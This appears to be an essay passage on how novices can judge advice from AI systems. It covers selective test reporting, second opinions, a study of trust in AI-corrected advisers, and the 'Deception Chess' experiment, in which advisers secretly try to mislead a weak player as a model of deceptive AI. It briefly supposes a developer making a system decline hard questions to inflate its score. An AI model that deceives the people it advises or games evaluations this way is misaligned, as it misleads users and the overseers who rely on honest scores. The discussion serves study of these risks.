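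Choosing which tests to report can make a true result nearly uninformative. Suppose a good system passes any given test with probability 60% and a mediocre one with probability 20%. If every system has to take the same single test, a pass is three times as likely from a good system as from a mediocre one. If each developer can instead run five independent tests and report one pass, a good system will have a pass to report 99% of the time and a mediocre one 67% of the time, so a reported pass is only about 1.5 times as likely from a good system. If the developer had to publish all five results, three passes and two failures would be almost seven times as likely from a good system.

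An independent tester can prevent this by choosing the test in advance and publishing every result. Erlei and colleagues cite encouraging evidence from other markets. When restaurants had to display hygiene grades, their practices improved and customers moved to better-rated places. Mandatory nutrition labels also changed what people bought. When labelling was voluntary, the makers of unhealthy products often left the information off.

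Public report cards had a worse side effect in health care, where they led providers to select patients by risk. An AI developer could similarly make a system decline hard questions, which would raise its score on the rest. A certificate should therefore report how many questions a system declined. Erlei and colleagues point out that most of this evidence comes from goods whose quality buyers discover through use, which are easier to regulate than a diagnosis nobody can check.

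### When somebody else catches the mistakes

Unlike a certificate, a second opinion can give a novice a separate cue about each answer. Suppose two AI systems each choose among ten diagnoses and are right 65% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly among the wrong diagnoses, they agree on about 44% of cases. The first system is right in 97% of the cases where they agree, but in only 40% of those where they disagree. A patient needs no medical training to see whether two diagnoses match, so a second opinion could greatly improve her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

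As with reviewers' endorsements, agreement between systems is weaker evidence that they are right when they tend to make the same mistakes. If two wrong answers match 60% of the time instead of 11%, systems that agree are right only 85% of the time.

A checker can also correct mistakes before the novice has to act on them. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied how such correction affects trust. In their experiment, 157 people played students planning their courses with a human adviser in a scripted online chat. For about half of them, the adviser initially overlooked that one of the chosen courses was invalid. Depending on the group, the adviser then found the mistake in a rule book, the adviser asked an AI assistant to check the plan, or an AI assistant stepped in automatically. Everyone ended up with a valid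 schedule.

People trusted the adviser less after a mistake, even though it did them no harm. Without AI, they rated the adviser's trustworthiness at 85 out of 100 when there was no mistake and 64 when there was one. When the adviser called on the AI, the ratings were 83 and 67. People were also less willing to use the adviser again. On a seven-point scale, willingness was 2.0 points lower after a mistake without AI, 1.2 points lower when the adviser called on the AI, and 0.6 points lower when the AI stepped in by itself. These results suggest that a mistake puts people off less when an AI is there as backup, but the differences between the drops could be due to chance because each group had fewer than 30 people.

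People who had seen the AI catch the mistake did not trust it significantly more than people who had seen a conversation without mistakes. Kim and colleagues suggest that users hold the human adviser responsible for the result and don't give the AI credit for its part. They also consider that participants had little evidence about the AI, which was right whenever it intervened and never explained its corrections. Checking a plan against a list of rules may also look like routine work that any program could do.

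The loss of trust in the adviser was reasonable, because someone who overlooks a rule probably knows the rules less well. But the student needs to know how many mistakes get past both the adviser and the AI. If the adviser makes a mistake in 10% of plans and the AI catches 90% of those mistakes, only 1% of students get a bad plan. A visible correction is evidence that the adviser makes mistakes and that the AI finds them, so the student can learn little about the finished plan from the correction alone. Yet on two of the three questions about the adviser and the AI as a team, ratings were lower after a corrected mistake.

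If the student relies on a checker, she still has to decide whether to trust the checker. She can't tell from one correction how many mistakes it misses. She would learn much more from a record of finished plans that later turned out to be invalid.

### Two games of chess with dishonest advisers

When experts disagree, a novice can listen to them argue, which was one of Goldman's sources of evidence. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal test of whether this works when some of the experts are lying. A weak player faces a chess program with advice from three stronger players, one of whom wants the weak player to win while the other two secretly want them to lose. The set-up is meant to model people who need advice from AI systems that may be deceiving them. Zane held only two games.

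In the first game, the player, Alex, played at about 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and the advisers at about 1500 to 1600. Alex won, but after one liar had confessed and two advisers remained, he gave the remaining liar a 70% chance of being honest.

Alex said he focused on judging the moves rather than the people. He found it much easier to tell whether a suggested move was good than to think of one himself. He knew enough chess to do this, so he does not represent the patient well.

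Alex was also lucky. The liar he trusted had planned to give good advice at first and betray him later, but the computer played so badly that the game was decided before the betrayal. This adviser argued against a strong-looking move by inventing a danger to Alex's queen. A chess engine later showed that the danger was real and that the lie had saved Alex from a possible blunder. Alex's suspicion also made honest advice less useful. He refused a winning simplification from Zane, the honest adviser, because it looked like a sacrifice.

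The second player was new to chess, unsure of the notation and short of time, and he lost. At the decisive moment he captured a rook on a liar's advice and lost his queen, although the honest adviser had insisted that the capture was a terrible blunder. Afterwards, he said he was sure that this adviser had been lying. He hadn't realised that there were two liars, but when he learned this he correctly named the other with 90% confidence.

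The player who identified both liars, at least in hindsight, still lost, and the winner misjudged his advisers. Knowing whom to distrust doesn't help much if someone has no time to work out what to do instead. The two games had different players, advisers and opponents, so they can't show much more than this.

In the comments, people disagreed about what the second game tested. Zane saw the confusion over notation and the lack of time as flaws in the experiment. One commenter replied that they were part of the problem being studied, because people who rely on far more capable advisers will also be confused and hurried, and honest advisers have to cope with that. Another objected that a player who keeps muddling the notation would lose even with three honest advisers, so people can learn little about deception from such a game.

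Commenters also disagreed about whether arguments favour the honest side. One expected honest advisers to benefit from giving details, because a liar has to invent them and may contradict himself. Another thought that debate fails once the gap in ability is too large, because the listener can follow only general principles while the right move depends on specifics. The second game fits this view, because the advisers could hardly discuss anything beyond the next move or two, and the honest one struggled to justify his suggestions in general terms.

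Several people proposed better tests. One wanted four to six short games instead of one long one. Another suggested a computer opponent weaker than the player, because losing to it would be stronger evidence that the deception had worked. A third proposed asking about a single move on which strong players agree but weak players can't decide. The player then couldn't learn whom to trust by watching how each adviser's suggestions turn out, as they can in a full game.
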